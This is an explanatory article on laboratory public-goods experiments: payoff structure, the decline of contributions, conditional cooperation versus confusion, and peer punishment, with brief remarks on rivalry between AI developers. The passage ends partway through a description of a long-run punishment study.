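# What sustains cooperation in public-goods experiments, and what carries over to competition over advanced AI

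## What is a public-goods game, and what does self-interest predict?

Rivals may all gain from mutual restraint even though each would gain more by breaking it. Companies and states competing over advanced artificial intelligence may be in this position, as fishing fleets and oil producers have long been. Researchers have tested the conditions for restraint most often in the laboratory, mainly with the public-goods game. Whether its results apply to AI depends first on how the game works.

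### The game and its payoffs

A public good is a benefit that reaches everyone in a group, whether or not they helped to pay for it. In the laboratory version each member of a group receives an endowment of tokens, which are worth money, and splits it between a private account and a shared account. A token in the private account keeps its value for its owner. The experimenter multiplies the tokens in the shared account and divides the proceeds equally among all members, including those who put nothing in. Everyone chooses at the same time. In the linear public-goods game, each player's earnings for a round are:

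payoff = (endowment − own contribution) + MPCR × total contributions

The marginal per capita return (MPCR) is the amount each group member, including the contributor, receives from one token contributed to the shared account. If the experimenter multiplies contributions by 1.6 and splits the result equally among four players, the MPCR is 1.6 ÷ 4, or 0.4.

The game is a dilemma only if the MPCR lies between 1/N and 1, where N is the number of players. In that range, a contributor gets back less than the token they give up, but the group as a whole gets back more. *Positive interactions may decrease cooperation in social dilemma experiments* studied Brazilian students in groups of four and, in one treatment, alternated the multiplier between 2 and 6. A multiplier of 2 gives an MPCR of 0.5, which makes the game a dilemma. A multiplier of 6 gives an MPCR of 1.5, which is above the upper limit,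 so even a selfish player does best by contributing everything.

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) used groups of four players, with 20 tokens per player and an MPCR of 0.4. The table uses these parameters to show one player's earnings, in tokens, for the two extreme choices.

| Other players who contribute all 20 tokens | Earnings from contributing 20 | Earnings from contributing 0 |
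|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

If all four players contribute everything, each earns 32. If all four keep their tokens, each earns 20. A lone free rider (a player who contributes nothing but still benefits from what the others contribute) earns 44, and the three contributors earn 24 each, which is less than under full cooperation but more than if nobody had contributed. If two players free ride, the two contributors earn only 16 each, less than they started with.

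Contributing tokens has much the same structure as restraint among competitors. In *Public Goods*, a survey of the field, the economist John Ledyard (1993) shows that the model also covers people who draw on a common resource and firms that choose how much to produce. A firm that limits its output keeps the price up for all its rivals, and each rival would prefer that the others limit theirs. Unlike in the table, the payoffs in those cases are not linear, so the selfish choice need not be at the extreme.

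### Why selfish players contribute nothing

In every row of the table, keeping all 20 tokens earns a player 12 more than contributing them. Each token in the shared account returns 0.4 to its contributor, a loss of 0.6, and 20 times 0.6 is 12. The same token brings the other three players 1.2 in total, but a player who cares only about their own earnings ignores that. Game theorists call contributing nothing a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the others do. In a single round, a selfish player therefore keeps everything, whether or not they expect the other three to contribute.

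Repeating the game for a known number of rounds does not change this prediction, because backward induction removes the incentive to contribute now to encourage others to contribute later. In the last of ten rounds, there is no later round to influence, so the single-round argument applies and nobody contributes. In round nine, players know that nobody will contribute in round ten whatever they do now, so nobody contributes in round nine either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Andreoni (1988), in *Why Free Ride?*, states that zero contributions in every round is the only equilibrium of his ten-round experiment, meaning the only set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. When players do not know which round is the last, the argument has no starting point, and indefinite repetition can give even selfish players a reason to cooperate.

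The prediction for a known number of rounds rests on stronger assumptions than the prediction for a single round. Fehr and Gächter list two assumptions, that people care only about their own material payoff and that they can carry out the backward reasoning. Players must also believe that the others are like this, and know that the others believe it of them. Andreoni, following work on the prisoner's dilemma by the game theorist David Kreps and colleagues, describes what happens if that shared belief fails. Suppose a selfish player suspects that some of the others have not grasped the incentives and will cooperate for as long as the group does. Free riding in round one would reveal the incentives to them and end cooperation that benefits the selfish player. The selfish player may do better to contribute for a while, appearing to be a cooperator, and stop shortly before the end. Selfishness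 can therefore explain early contributions but not contributions in the final round, which is why experimenters look at that round with particular care.

### A typical session

The standard protocol is designed to remove every reason to contribute except the ones under study. Fehr and Gächter ran their main sessions in January and February 1996 with 112 students from many fields other than economics. They recruited by letter to private addresses to reduce the chance that participants knew one another. The students sat at computers and never learned who else was in their group. The instructions avoided moral language and called the public good a "project". Everyone knew that a treatment would last exactly ten rounds. After each round of the basic game, participants saw their group's total contribution. A session took about two hours, and participants earned $34 on average, including a $12.50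 show-up fee.

Other experiments vary the details. Andreoni used groups of five, 50 tokens a round and an MPCR of 0.5. *The determinants of trust* took the game beyond students and the laboratory, using a four-player version with a multiplier of 1.6 with large, representative samples in six OECD countries.

Experimenters can keep the same groups together for all rounds, which is called a partners design, or reshuffle them after every round, which is called a strangers design. Andreoni introduced these terms to test whether people contribute early and stop later because they are playing strategically or because they are still learning the game. He assigned 20 students to a strangers session, in which a computer formed four new groups of five each round, while 15 others played in fixed groups in an adjacent room. Both sets of students faced the same payoffs and had the same number of rounds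 in which to learn, but only the partners could hope to influence how their current companions would treat them later.

A strangers design is not quite a series of one-round games, because participants may meet again by chance. With 24 people in groups of four, the chance of facing the same three people in the next round is well under one in a thousand. Fehr and Gächter checked whether such repeat meetings mattered by running six-round "perfect strangers" sessions, in which no two participants met twice and everyone knew it. Contributions were slightly lower than among ordinary strangers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Random reshuffling therefore seems close enough to one-off play for most purposes.

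Fixed groups raise the opposite worry, that players will build personal reputations. In the treatments that showed each member's contribution, Fehr and Gächter listed the other three members in a new random order every round. A player could see that somebody had contributed nothing but could not tell whether it was the same person as last time. Players in fixed groups therefore knew their group's history but not each member's record. Companies and governments differ from these players because they know one another by name.

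### Contributions and efficiency

Experimenters report cooperation mainly as the average share of the endowment that players contribute, often with the share of players who contribute nothing. They measure how well off the group is separately, using efficiency, which Ledyard describes as the sum of payoffs as a percentage of the maximum attainable.

In the four-player example, the group can earn at most 128 tokens, four times 32. If nobody contributes, the group keeps its 80 tokens, so efficiency is still 62.5 percent. This minimum depends on the parameters; with four players and an MPCR of 0.75, it would be 33 percent. Efficiency figures from experiments with different payoffs are therefore hard to compare. Within the basic game, however, efficiency rises with cooperation, because every token contributed to the shared account adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total earnings.

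High contributions no longer ensure high efficiency once players can spend money on influencing each other. Suppose that after each round players may pay to reduce another's income, at the prices Fehr and Gächter set: two punishment points cost the punisher 2 tokens, and each point takes 10 percent of the target's earnings for the round. Three players contribute everything and the fourth nothing, so contributions stand at 75 percent and the group earns 116 tokens. Each contributor then assigns two points to the free rider, who loses 60 percent of 44 tokens, or 26.4. The three punishers spend 6 tokens in total. The group is left with 83.6 tokens, which is an efficiency of 65 percent and barely more than the four would have earned by contributing nothing.

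In the first round of the actual experiment, too, the opportunity to punish raised contributions, but groups earned roughly 40 percent less than in the same game without it. A finding that some measure "raised cooperation" therefore does not show that anyone was better off. An early loss can be worthwhile if it leads to higher contributions in later rounds, and how often it does is an empirical question.

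### Where the experiments came from

Economists long considered the prediction of free riding almost self-evident. In the 1970s, the sociologist Gerald Marwell and his colleague Ruth Ames tested it in the first sustained series of experiments on free riding. In *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?*, Marwell and Ames (1981) distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, that groups will provide less of a public good than would be best for them, from a strong version, that they will provide virtually none. To check that they had the theory right, they sent a description of their set-up to six economists and a sociologist. Six of the seven made predictions, and five of those six said the theory implied contributions of zero or close to it.

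The basic experiment was run by telephone and mail. Thirty-two high-school students in Madison, Wisconsin, each received 225 tokens and were told they belonged to a group of 80. A token in the "individual exchange" earned one cent. A token in the "group exchange" earned an average of 2.2 cents for the whole group, split equally among its members, so a student who contributed a dollar's worth of tokens got back less than three cents. The students still put 42 percent of their tokens in the group exchange. Across a dozen variations, contributions were usually between 40 and 60 percent. The main exception was a set of first-semester graduate students in economics, who contributed 20 percent.

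Economists doubted the design, and some of their objections were sound. The group exchange paid out in steps because pilot tests had suggested that students understood a stepped table better. Ledyard points out that if the total was just short of a step, one more token could be worth 55 cents to its contributor, so contributing nothing was not strictly a dominant strategy. He objects more sharply to the fictitious group of 80, since participants who suspect deception may not believe the payoffs either. The students also decided only once or twice, so they had little chance to learn from experience.

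Mark Isaac, James Walker and Susan Thomas met most of these objections in a 1984 experiment that Ledyard singles out for its craftsmanship. University of Arizona students played ten rounds at computer terminals, in real groups of four or ten, with a smooth payoff. The researchers also identified the MPCR as a variable in its own right and named it. Players contributed an average of 26 percent of their tokens when the MPCR was 0.3 and 58 percent when it was 0.75. Self-interest predicts zero in both cases, so it explains neither the level of contributions nor the difference between them. Players evidently respond to how much a contribution costs them, or to how much good it does, even though contributing always reduces their own earnings.

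Ledyard's 1995 survey in the *Handbook of Experimental Economics* summarized the findings of the first generation of experiments. In a single round, or at the start of a series, people contribute about half of what would be best for the group. Contributions usually fall over later rounds, and face-to-face talk raises them. Ledyard treats even these regularities with some suspicion. By his count, a simple version of the game involves at least twelve design decisions, including the number of players, whether they can talk, whether contributions are public and how many rounds there are. For each decision, at least one experimenter had found a significant effect on contributions.

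## Why do contributions start near half and then fall?

The fall in contributions has proved one of the more reliable findings in Ledyard's survey. In Andreoni's 1988 experiment, players in fixed groups contributed 48 percent of their tokens in the first round and 12 percent in the tenth, while players in reshuffled groups went from 51 percent to 24 percent. Andreoni's *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (1995) recorded a fall from 56 percent to 26.5 percent in nearly the same game. In the six Zurich sessions reported in Fischbacher and Gächter's *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (2009), contributions started at about 40 percent on average and fell in every session. Burton-Chellew and West (2021) compared 237 games and found an average fall of 2.4 percentage points a round, as cited in Burton-Chellew and Guérin's *Self-interested learning is more important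 than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (2022). The rate depends on group size and the marginal per-capita return (MPCR).

Something must change between the first round and the last to make contributions fall. Purely selfish players who understood the game would contribute nothing from the start, and players with a fixed taste for giving would keep contributing. Players may be learning how the payoffs work, finding out how little the others contribute, or running out of later rounds in which anyone could repay them.

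### The restart effect

If players contribute only because they have not yet realized that keeping tokens pays more, contributions should fall as they learn and then stay low. Andreoni tested this in the second run of his experiment by telling players after round ten that they had finished early and would play another ten rounds. Partners stayed in their groups and strangers kept changing theirs. He stopped after three of the new rounds because his budget was small, so the announcement was untrue, and he advises others to avoid such deception where they can.

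In round 11, Partners' average contribution returned to just 0.2 tokens below its round 1 level, and six of the 15 gave exactly what they had given in round 1. Over the next two rounds, their contributions stayed close to those of rounds 2 and 3. Strangers reacted more weakly. Their contributions rose from 9.9 tokens to 14.5, then dropped to 5.3 by round 13.

The restart rules out the simplest learning explanation, that contributions fall only because players gradually discover the best choice. A player who has understood that contributing costs money does not forget it between one round and the next. Behavior in round ten is also evidence against this explanation. Nine of the 30 partners in the two runs still contributed then, although they believed the game was about to end. Five of those nine had contributed nothing in some earlier round, so they had evidently found the selfish option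 and moved away from it.

The restart does not rule out strategic play, because ten new rounds give partners a new reason to look cooperative. Andreoni thought he could rule it out by comparing partners with strangers. If early giving were strategic, partners should give more, but in his data they gave less in all ten rounds.

Other studies have not reproduced that result. Rachel Croson repeated the experiment, and her results in *Partners and strangers revisited* (1996) again contradict simple learning but are compatible with strategic play. Her groups had four members instead of five, and she drew the strangers' groups from pools of only 12 people, as Andreoni and Croson describe in a later comparison. *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (Houser and Kurzban, 2002) lists three studies, including Croson's, in which reshuffling groups lowered contributions, two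 in which it made no difference, and only one, Andreoni's, in which it raised them. Some of the early giving in fixed groups is therefore probably strategic, but strategy cannot explain why strangers also start near half.

### The strategy method and player types

Contributions may fall because players react to one another. Someone willing to contribute as long as others do will cut back after seeing them give less. This is hard to confirm from ordinary play, because a player whose contributions rise and fall with the group's might be returning kindness, protecting a reputation or waiting for a better moment to stop. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, adapted the strategy method, in which players state in advance what they would do in every situation that might arise.

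Their game had four players with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4, and everyone knew they would play it only once. All participants first answered ten control questions about the payoffs correctly. Each then chose an "unconditional contribution" without knowing what the others would do. Next, each filled in a table with 21 entries, stating how much they would contribute for each whole-number average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. Finally, the roll of a four-sided die selected one member of each group to contribute according to their table, while the other three made their unconditional contributions.

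Suppose the other three players give 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6, and the fourth player entered 5 in her table for that average. She then contributes 5, whatever her unconditional contribution was. The shared account holds 23 tokens and pays 9.2 to each member, so she ends with 24.2.

The die could pick any player, so any entry in a player's table could cost that player real money. The others have already decided by the time the table applies, so a selfish player should write 21 zeros. A player who writes rising numbers cannot be building a reputation, because there is only one round.

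Of the 44 Zurich students, 22 were conditional cooperators, meaning that they contributed more when others did. Thirteen entered zero whatever the others gave. Six had hump-shaped tables, which means they roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns. Fischbacher and Gächter later used the same method with 140 students and found 55 percent conditional cooperators, 23 percent free riders and 12 percent with hump-shaped tables.

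Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others' contributions exactly. Most of the rest tended to give less than the others, which Fischbacher and colleagues call a "self-serving bias". Fewer than one in eight of the conditional cooperators' entries were above what the others gave.

These types also suggest why contributions start somewhere in the middle. In the first round nobody has seen how the others behave, so conditional cooperators have to guess how much others will give. In the 2001 experiment they gave 8.4 tokens unconditionally, a little over 40 percent of the endowment, while players with all-zero tables gave 2.0. The average for all players was 6.7 tokens, about a third of the endowment. On this account, the starting level depends on how much conditional cooperators expect others to give and how many players are free riders.

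### How imperfect matching brings contributions down

In a group of four, for example, three players might follow such a rule by each contributing 0.9 times the average that the other three members gave in the previous round. The fourth always contributes nothing. The three begin by contributing 12 tokens each. Each sees that the others gave 12, 12 and 0, an average of 8, and so contributes 7.2 in the second round. The others' average is then 4.8, so each gives 4.32 in the third, and contributions keep falling by 40 percent a round.

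| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four players who match fully | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0% |
| Four players who give 0.9 of the others' average | 12 | 10.8 | 9.72 | 8.75 | 10% |
| Three who match fully, one free rider | 12 | 8 | 5.33 | 3.56 | 33% |
| Three who give 0.9 of the others' average, one free rider | 12 | 7.2 | 4.32 | 2.59 | 40% |

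*Tokens per contributing player.*

With these numbers, the free rider causes most of the decline, but incomplete matching is enough to cause one on its own. If four people each aim to give nine-tenths of what the others give, their contributions will halve within seven rounds, although none of them would keep everything while the others gave. Contributions hold steady only if everyone matches fully and no one free rides.

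Fischbacher and Gächter did the same kind of calculation with real players' rules. Their 140 students filled in the contribution table and also played ten rounds in reshuffled groups. Half the sessions began with the table and half with the ten rounds. In each round, players also guessed what the other three would give on average and earned a small bonus if they came close. Combining a player's table with her guess gives a forecast of her contribution. If she wrote that she would give 5 tokens when the others gave an average of 8, and she now expects 8, the forecast is that she will contribute 5.

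A player's new expectation was a weighted average of their old one (weight about 0.57) and what the others had just contributed (about 0.42). Someone who expected 10 tokens and saw an average of 6 would next expect about 8.3. Expectations therefore lag behind contributions, which slows the decline.

Fischbacher and Gächter simulated the ten rounds with artificial players to separate the effects of expectations and willingness to contribute. When the simulated players updated their expectations as real people did but fully matched what they expected others to contribute, contributions stayed at about the initial 8 tokens, so updating alone did not cause the decline. When the simulated players instead followed the tables that real participants had filled in, contributions fell, and a model that combined these tables with the real updating closely reproduced the average decline. Fischbacher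 and Gächter conclude that imperfect matching drives the decline and that free riders only speed it up.

In one of their simulations, every player followed the same averaged rule and contributed 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 times the others' average contribution. If everyone expects the others to repeat their last contribution, a group that starts at 8 tokens drops to 4.4, then 2.8, then 2.1, and levels off at about 1.7. Real groups decline more slowly because real expectations lag. With realistic updating, groups of identical players declined in almost the same way as groups of varied players, except in the last few rounds, when contributions in the identical groups stopped falling.

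The averaged rule already includes the free riders' zeros, which lower its slope, so the simulation shows only that it matters little whether unwillingness is concentrated in a few people or spread over everyone. It does not test what would happen if the free riders left the group, which would make a large difference in the worked example.

The close fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Fischbacher and Gächter estimated how much weight players put on their tables and on their expectations from the same ten rounds that the model then reproduced. Players gave more than their tables prescribed, especially early on, but less than they expected others to give. The model also predicts average contributions much better than individual ones, for which the correlation between predicted and actual contributions is 0.46.

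### The case for confusion

All of this assumes that players understand the game. If many do not, some contributions are mistakes. In most experiments mistakes would cancel out, but here the selfish choice is to contribute nothing and nobody can contribute less, so every error by a selfish player looks like generosity. As these players learn that contributing nothing earns them the most, contributions fall, even if nobody was ever kind or disappointed.

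Andreoni made the first systematic attempt to separate kindness from confusion in 1995. He compared three conditions with 40 students in each, all playing ten rounds in reshuffled groups of five. The first was the ordinary game. In the second, he paid players by how their earnings ranked within the group, with 95 cents a round for the highest, 87 for the next, and so on down to 65 for the lowest. Contributing nothing was still the way to finish first, but cooperation could no longer make the group richer because the total prize money was fixed. Anyone who contributed in this condition was probably confused. In the third condition, players saw their rank but received their ordinary earnings, which let him separate the effect of being paid by rank from the effect of seeing it.

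When players were paid by rank, their contributions started at 33 percent of their tokens and fell to 5 percent. Averaged over all rounds, players contributed 44 percent in the ordinary game, 23 percent when they saw their rank but were not paid by it, and 13 percent when they were paid by it. Andreoni then measured cooperation by counting the players who contributed anything. He attributed at least a third of it to confusion and at least 43 percent to kindness, which included altruism, fairness and the pleasure of giving. The rest could have come from either confusion or kindness.

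Confusion accounted for 81 percent of cooperation in round one and 27 percent by round five. Kindness rose from 31 percent to 60 percent over the same period and later fell back. Andreoni thinks people first learned the incentives, then tried to cooperate deliberately, and gave up when too few others joined them. He attributes the later part of the decline to "frustrated attempts at kindness".

Houser and Kurzban replaced the other players with computers in one of two conditions. In the human condition, 20 students at the University of Arizona played ten rounds in fixed groups of four with an MPCR of 0.5. In the computer condition, each of 32 students played with three computers, whose total contribution in each round was based on the average in the human groups. The students learned this total before they decided and knew that nothing they did would change it. Contributing could help nobody,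 except perhaps the experimenters, who would pay out less.

People playing with computers still contributed, starting at 46 percent and falling to 14 percent. In the human groups, contributions fell only from 62 percent to 51 percent. Over the whole game, contributions to computer groups were 54 percent of those to human groups, which is Houser and Kurzban's estimate of the share due to confusion. The decline among people playing with computers was nearly three times as large as the decline in the human groups. If confusion fades equally fast in both settings, learning would explain the entire fall in the human groups, and deliberate cooperation would have grown.

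Houser and Kurzban's estimate of confusion roughly agrees with Andreoni's, but their evidence about the decline is more limited. It comes from five human groups in which contributions hardly fell, and the fall was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. Conditional cooperators have little reason to be disappointed when contributions stay above half, and Houser and Kurzban suggest that frustration may have been rarer among their players than among Andreoni's.

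Burton-Chellew and West made this argument in 2013 in *Prosocial preferences do not explain human cooperation in public-goods games*. Burton-Chellew and Guérin cite it among the experiments that replaced the other players with computers or with a "black box". Participants put money into the black box and get some back, without knowing that other people affect the return. Contributions fall in black-box games much as they do in the ordinary game, and retaliation can't explain that fall because participants don't know there are other players.

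Critics could object that a game against a black box is a different game, so Burton-Chellew and Guérin kept the standard rules and changed only what players saw after each round. Their 616 participants, mostly students in Lausanne, played nine rounds in fixed groups of four with an MPCR of 0.4. Depending on the group, players saw the group members' contributions, their own earnings, both, or neither.

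A player who understands the game and knows what the others contributed can calculate her own earnings, so seeing those earnings gives her no new information. If conditional cooperation drives the decline, players who see only contributions should behave like players who see both contributions and earnings.

Contributions fell from 47 percent to 29 percent in groups that saw only contributions, and from 49 percent to 18 percent in groups that saw only their own earnings. In groups that saw both, contributions fell 1.5 percentage points a round faster than in groups that saw only contributions, but the decline was not significantly different from that in groups that saw only earnings. About 17 percent of the groups that saw only contributions contributed more at the end than at the start, compared with 2 percent of those that saw only earnings.

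Burton-Chellew and Guérin also had everyone play a single round with three computers that contributed at random, once before the main game and once after. In the first of these rounds, 82 percent of participants contributed, giving 41 percent of their tokens on average. That is close to the usual starting level among people, and a rival explanation for that level is that players who are unsure what earns the most choose something in the middle. At the end, only a quarter correctly answered that the most profitable contribution in a single round does not depend on what others give. When asked about their motives, 54 percent said they wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves, and 28 percent said they wanted to avoid unequal outcomes.

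These results suggest that some players whom the strategy method classes as conditional cooperators may be selfish but mistaken about the payoffs. A selfish player who believes that contributing pays when others contribute, as it does in many situations outside the laboratory, will fill in the table with contributions that rise with those of others. The share of players who wrongly said that the best contribution depends on what others give, 53 percent, is similar to the share classed as conditional cooperators, 50 to 55 percent.

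### Replies to the confusion account

Defenders of conditional cooperation reply first that careful instructions remove most confusion. Fischbacher and his colleagues required participants to answer every control question correctly before continuing, whereas Burton-Chellew and Guérin allowed two attempts and then showed the answer. Wang and colleagues used the stricter rule in a 2024 experiment and reported that only 2.5 to 4 percent of participants misunderstood the game. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, a study of single-round games, 2.8 percent of participants said they had not fully understood the task, and excluding them did not change the results.

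Such figures depend heavily on the question. Wang and colleagues asked how much a player should contribute to earn the most if the others had given 30 units in total. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74 percent of participants in one of Wang's two studies wrongly said that the best contribution depends on what the others give, even after passing the quiz. A player can work out that giving zero earns the most against one total without seeing that this is true for every total. Strømland and colleagues also cite a much larger experiment, with 2,042 participants. About 40 percent of them failed a question like Wang's after passing a quiz, and the confused players' contribution tables differed from those of the rest.

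Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, also object that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so they could not show that their quiz had made the difference. Their other objection is that participants in that study still contributed substantial amounts to computers. Measured confusion also varies with wording, such as whether participants take from a shared account or give to one. Some participants misjudge what would be best for the group as well as for themselves.

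A better reply is that seeing one's earnings may direct attention to money as well as teach. Andreoni's third condition supports this, since showing players their rank, with payoffs unchanged, cut average contributions from 44 percent to 23 percent. Some of that drop may reflect clearer understanding, but some probably reflects a stronger wish to come out ahead. The same could be true in Lausanne, although players there never saw each other's earnings.

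Burton-Chellew and Guérin's claim that information about others has a negligible effect is also stronger than their data support. Contributions fell 0.9 percentage points a round faster in groups that saw others' contributions than in groups that saw nothing. The difference was not statistically significant, but only 21 groups saw nothing, and the data are compatible with an effect of more than two points a round, which would be comparable to the average decline across the 237 games.

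The evidence on experience is mixed. Fischbacher and Gächter found that students who had just played ten rounds filled in their tables much as students who had not played did. If the rising numbers in the tables were mistakes about the payoffs, ten rounds of practice should have corrected at least some of them. But Burton-Chellew and Guérin cite a later experiment by Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) in which conditional cooperation weakened with experience.

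The restart effect is still hard for the learning account to explain, though less so than it first appears. In Lausanne, players who had seen their earnings were contributing less than a fifth of their tokens by the last round with other people. In the single round with computers that followed, average contributions were between 27 and 35 percent in every treatment. This seems like a restart effect, even though no other person could benefit. Computers that choose at random contribute about half their tokens on average, so a player who mistakenly thinks it pays to match the others would contribute more with them than with people who had nearly stopped contributing. Some of the jump after Andreoni's restart may have had a similar cause.

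### Experienced and well-advised players

The two accounts differ most in what they imply for players unlike first-year students, such as companies and governments, which can pay people to work out their payoffs and have often faced similar choices before. If confusion explains both the start near half and the decline, these players should contribute little from the first round. Better advice would then reduce cooperation, and only a change in the payoffs, or a future in which restraint is profitable, could raise it.

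If conditional cooperation is the main cause, understanding the payoffs matters much less. Players who understood them would still contribute when they expected others to, and reliable news that others were contributing would help more than any explanation of the rules. Cooperation would be fragile for a different reason: each player would respond to a rival's cut in contributions with a slightly larger cut, as an AI developer might cut back on safety after seeing a competitor skip a test.

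Experiments with people who understood the game support a mixture of the two. Andreoni describes work by Isaac and Walker in which people who had already played a public-goods game played again, and their contributions again started high and fell, so experience alone did not turn them into free riders. The questionnaire at the end of his 1995 experiment gives more direct evidence. Of the 40 players in the ordinary game, 38 could identify the choice that would earn them most, yet 22 had contributed something in the last round. At most two of those 22 misunderstood the incentives, so about half of all players knowingly gave money away, even though groups were reshuffled and there was no later round to influence.

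However, their contributions averaged only 26.5 percent in that round, and 5 percent under payment by rank, where almost everyone had learned to keep their tokens. Confusion therefore probably raises the usual starting level of about half, and advisers would remove much of that increase. The cooperation that remains after good advice depends on what others do. In the basic game, a player can respond to a free rider only by contributing less, and each token withheld costs the other contributors as much as it costs the free rider.

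## Does punishment by other players sustain cooperation, and is it worth its cost?

Peer punishment means paying some of one's own earnings to reduce another player's. It lets contributors act against a free rider without hurting the rest of the group. Experimenters add it as a second stage in each round, in which players see what every member contributed and each decides whether to pay to reduce anyone's earnings. Nobody receives what the punisher pays or what the target loses, so both amounts come out of the group's total.

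The cost-to-impact ratio compares these two amounts. At a ratio of 1:3, a punisher who spends one token takes three from the target. Fehr and Gächter instead used points that each took 10 percent of the target's earnings. The price of a point rose as a player assigned more of them to the same person, from 1 token for the first to 5 for the tenth.

In the earlier group of three full contributors and one free rider, the free rider has 44 tokens before any fines. If each contributor assigns her one point, they pay 3 tokens in total and she loses 13.2, leaving her with 30.8. She would have earned 32 by contributing. A contributor who imposed the same fine alone would pay 4 tokens and end the round with 20, the amount she started with.

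Selfish players would never use the new punishment stage. Punishing costs money, and in the last round it cannot influence anything later, so nobody would punish then. A threat to punish in that round is therefore empty, and by the same backward reasoning as in the basic game, nobody would punish in any earlier round either. Even players who want free riders fined would each prefer that somebody else paid for it, which makes punishment itself a public good.

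### Contributions with and without punishment

Fehr and Gächter's participants played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The order varied by session, and participants learned about the second ten rounds only after finishing the first. The figures are average contributions out of 20 tokens.

| Groups | Rounds | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | All ten | 3.7 | 11.5 |
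| Strangers | Final | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners | All ten | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners | Final | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Punishment stopped the usual decline in contributions among strangers and reversed it among partners. In the final round with punishment, 82.5 percent of partners contributed everything, while 53 percent of the same people contributed nothing in the final round without it. Contributions jumped as soon as a session switched to the punishment game and dropped as soon as it switched away.

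Players also saw each member's contribution in the punishment game but only the group total in the basic game. That difference probably does not explain the result. Fehr and Gächter ran two extra sessions of the basic game in which players saw every contribution, and these players contributed no more than those in the main sessions of the basic game.

Players mostly punished those who contributed less than the others. In fixed groups, a player who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average and so lost about two-thirds of her earnings. Each further token below the others' average brought about 0.42 more points in fixed groups and 0.24 among strangers. For someone earning 30 tokens, those points would mean losing about 1.25 tokens in fixed groups and 0.7 among strangers. Keeping a token gains only 0.6, so free riding no longer paid in either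 design, though the margin was much smaller among strangers.

Selfish players could therefore have contributed only to avoid the fines, even in the last round, because punishment came in the same round as the contribution. Strangers had less basis for judging how much to contribute, since they met a new group each round and could not settle on a common standard. Their most common contribution in the final round was 15 tokens, which only 14 percent of them chose.

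### Why punish a stranger?

In a fixed group, a player who punishes others can earn back the cost. Players who had held something back and were fined gave more in the next round in 89 percent of cases, by an average of 4.6 tokens. An increase of that size returns 1.84 tokens a round to the punisher, which soon covers the cost of a few punishment points.

Strangers get almost no such return. Those who were fined responded nearly as strongly, raising their contributions in 78 percent of cases, with an average increase of 3.8 tokens. But in a session of 24 people, the chance that the punisher and the target meet again in the next round is 3 in 23. The expected return is therefore about 0.2 tokens a round, which can cover only a light fine early in the game. In the "perfect strangers" sessions, where no two people met twice, only other people could benefit from the target's higher contributions,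 so the punisher's return was zero. Even so, these players' use of punishment did not differ significantly from that of ordinary strangers.

Elster (2005) explains why Fehr calls this "altruistic punishment". If A punishes B and B later behaves better toward C, A has paid for C's benefit. The punishment is altruistic at least in its consequences, whether or not A meant to help anyone. Fehr and Gächter point to anger as the motive. They found that free riding provoked strong negative emotions among cooperators, which grew stronger the further a free rider fell below the group's standard. The anger may be useful even if the punisher gains nothing from it, because it makes the threat of punishment credible.

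When someone fines a free rider, it is hard to tell whether they are acting out of anger or trying to teach her, because the fine both hurts her and shows her that someone objected. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) made this point in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* and designed a test in which people could pay for punishment that the target would never learn about, which could satisfy a desire for revenge but could not deter.

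Whatever the motive for punishing, not every player needs to have it for cooperation to last. Fehr and Gächter describe a model by Fehr and the economist Klaus Schmidt in which some players care about fairness and others are selfish. In this model, a fair-minded minority can be enough to make everyone contribute when players can punish each other. Without punishment, even a fair-minded majority cannot sustain cooperation if the rest are selfish.

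### How long it takes to recover the cost

Fines destroy money immediately, while the gains from better behavior come later. In the example above, the three punishment points cost the group 16.2 tokens, 3 from the punishers and 13.2 from the free rider. Every extra token contributed adds 0.6 to the group's total. If the free rider contributes everything from then on, the group gains 12 tokens a round and recovers the loss in two rounds. If she contributes only 4.6 tokens more, the average response among partners, recovery takes six rounds.

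Fehr and Gächter saw this pattern in group earnings. Partners earned less with punishment at first, drew ahead in round four and earned about 20 percent more by the final round. Strangers drew ahead only in the last two rounds and ended about 10 percent ahead. A group that earns more in a given round may still not have made up its earlier losses. Part of the late advantage also comes from falling contributions in the groups without punishment, which in a longer game would have stopped falling once they reached zero.

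In *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008), Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 rounds and concluded that punishment was clearly beneficial in the longer games. Once a group has established a credible threat of punishment, it rarely needs to carry it out, so it keeps the higher contributions while spending little on imposing fines.

A later long experiment found a similar but weaker effect. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2024), in *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, had 224 students at the University of Guelph in Canada play 40 rounds in fixed groups of four. The payoffs were the same as in Zurich, but players did not know how many rounds there would be. In some groups, players could fine each other, paying one token for each 10 percent taken from the target's earnings. Others played the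 basic game.

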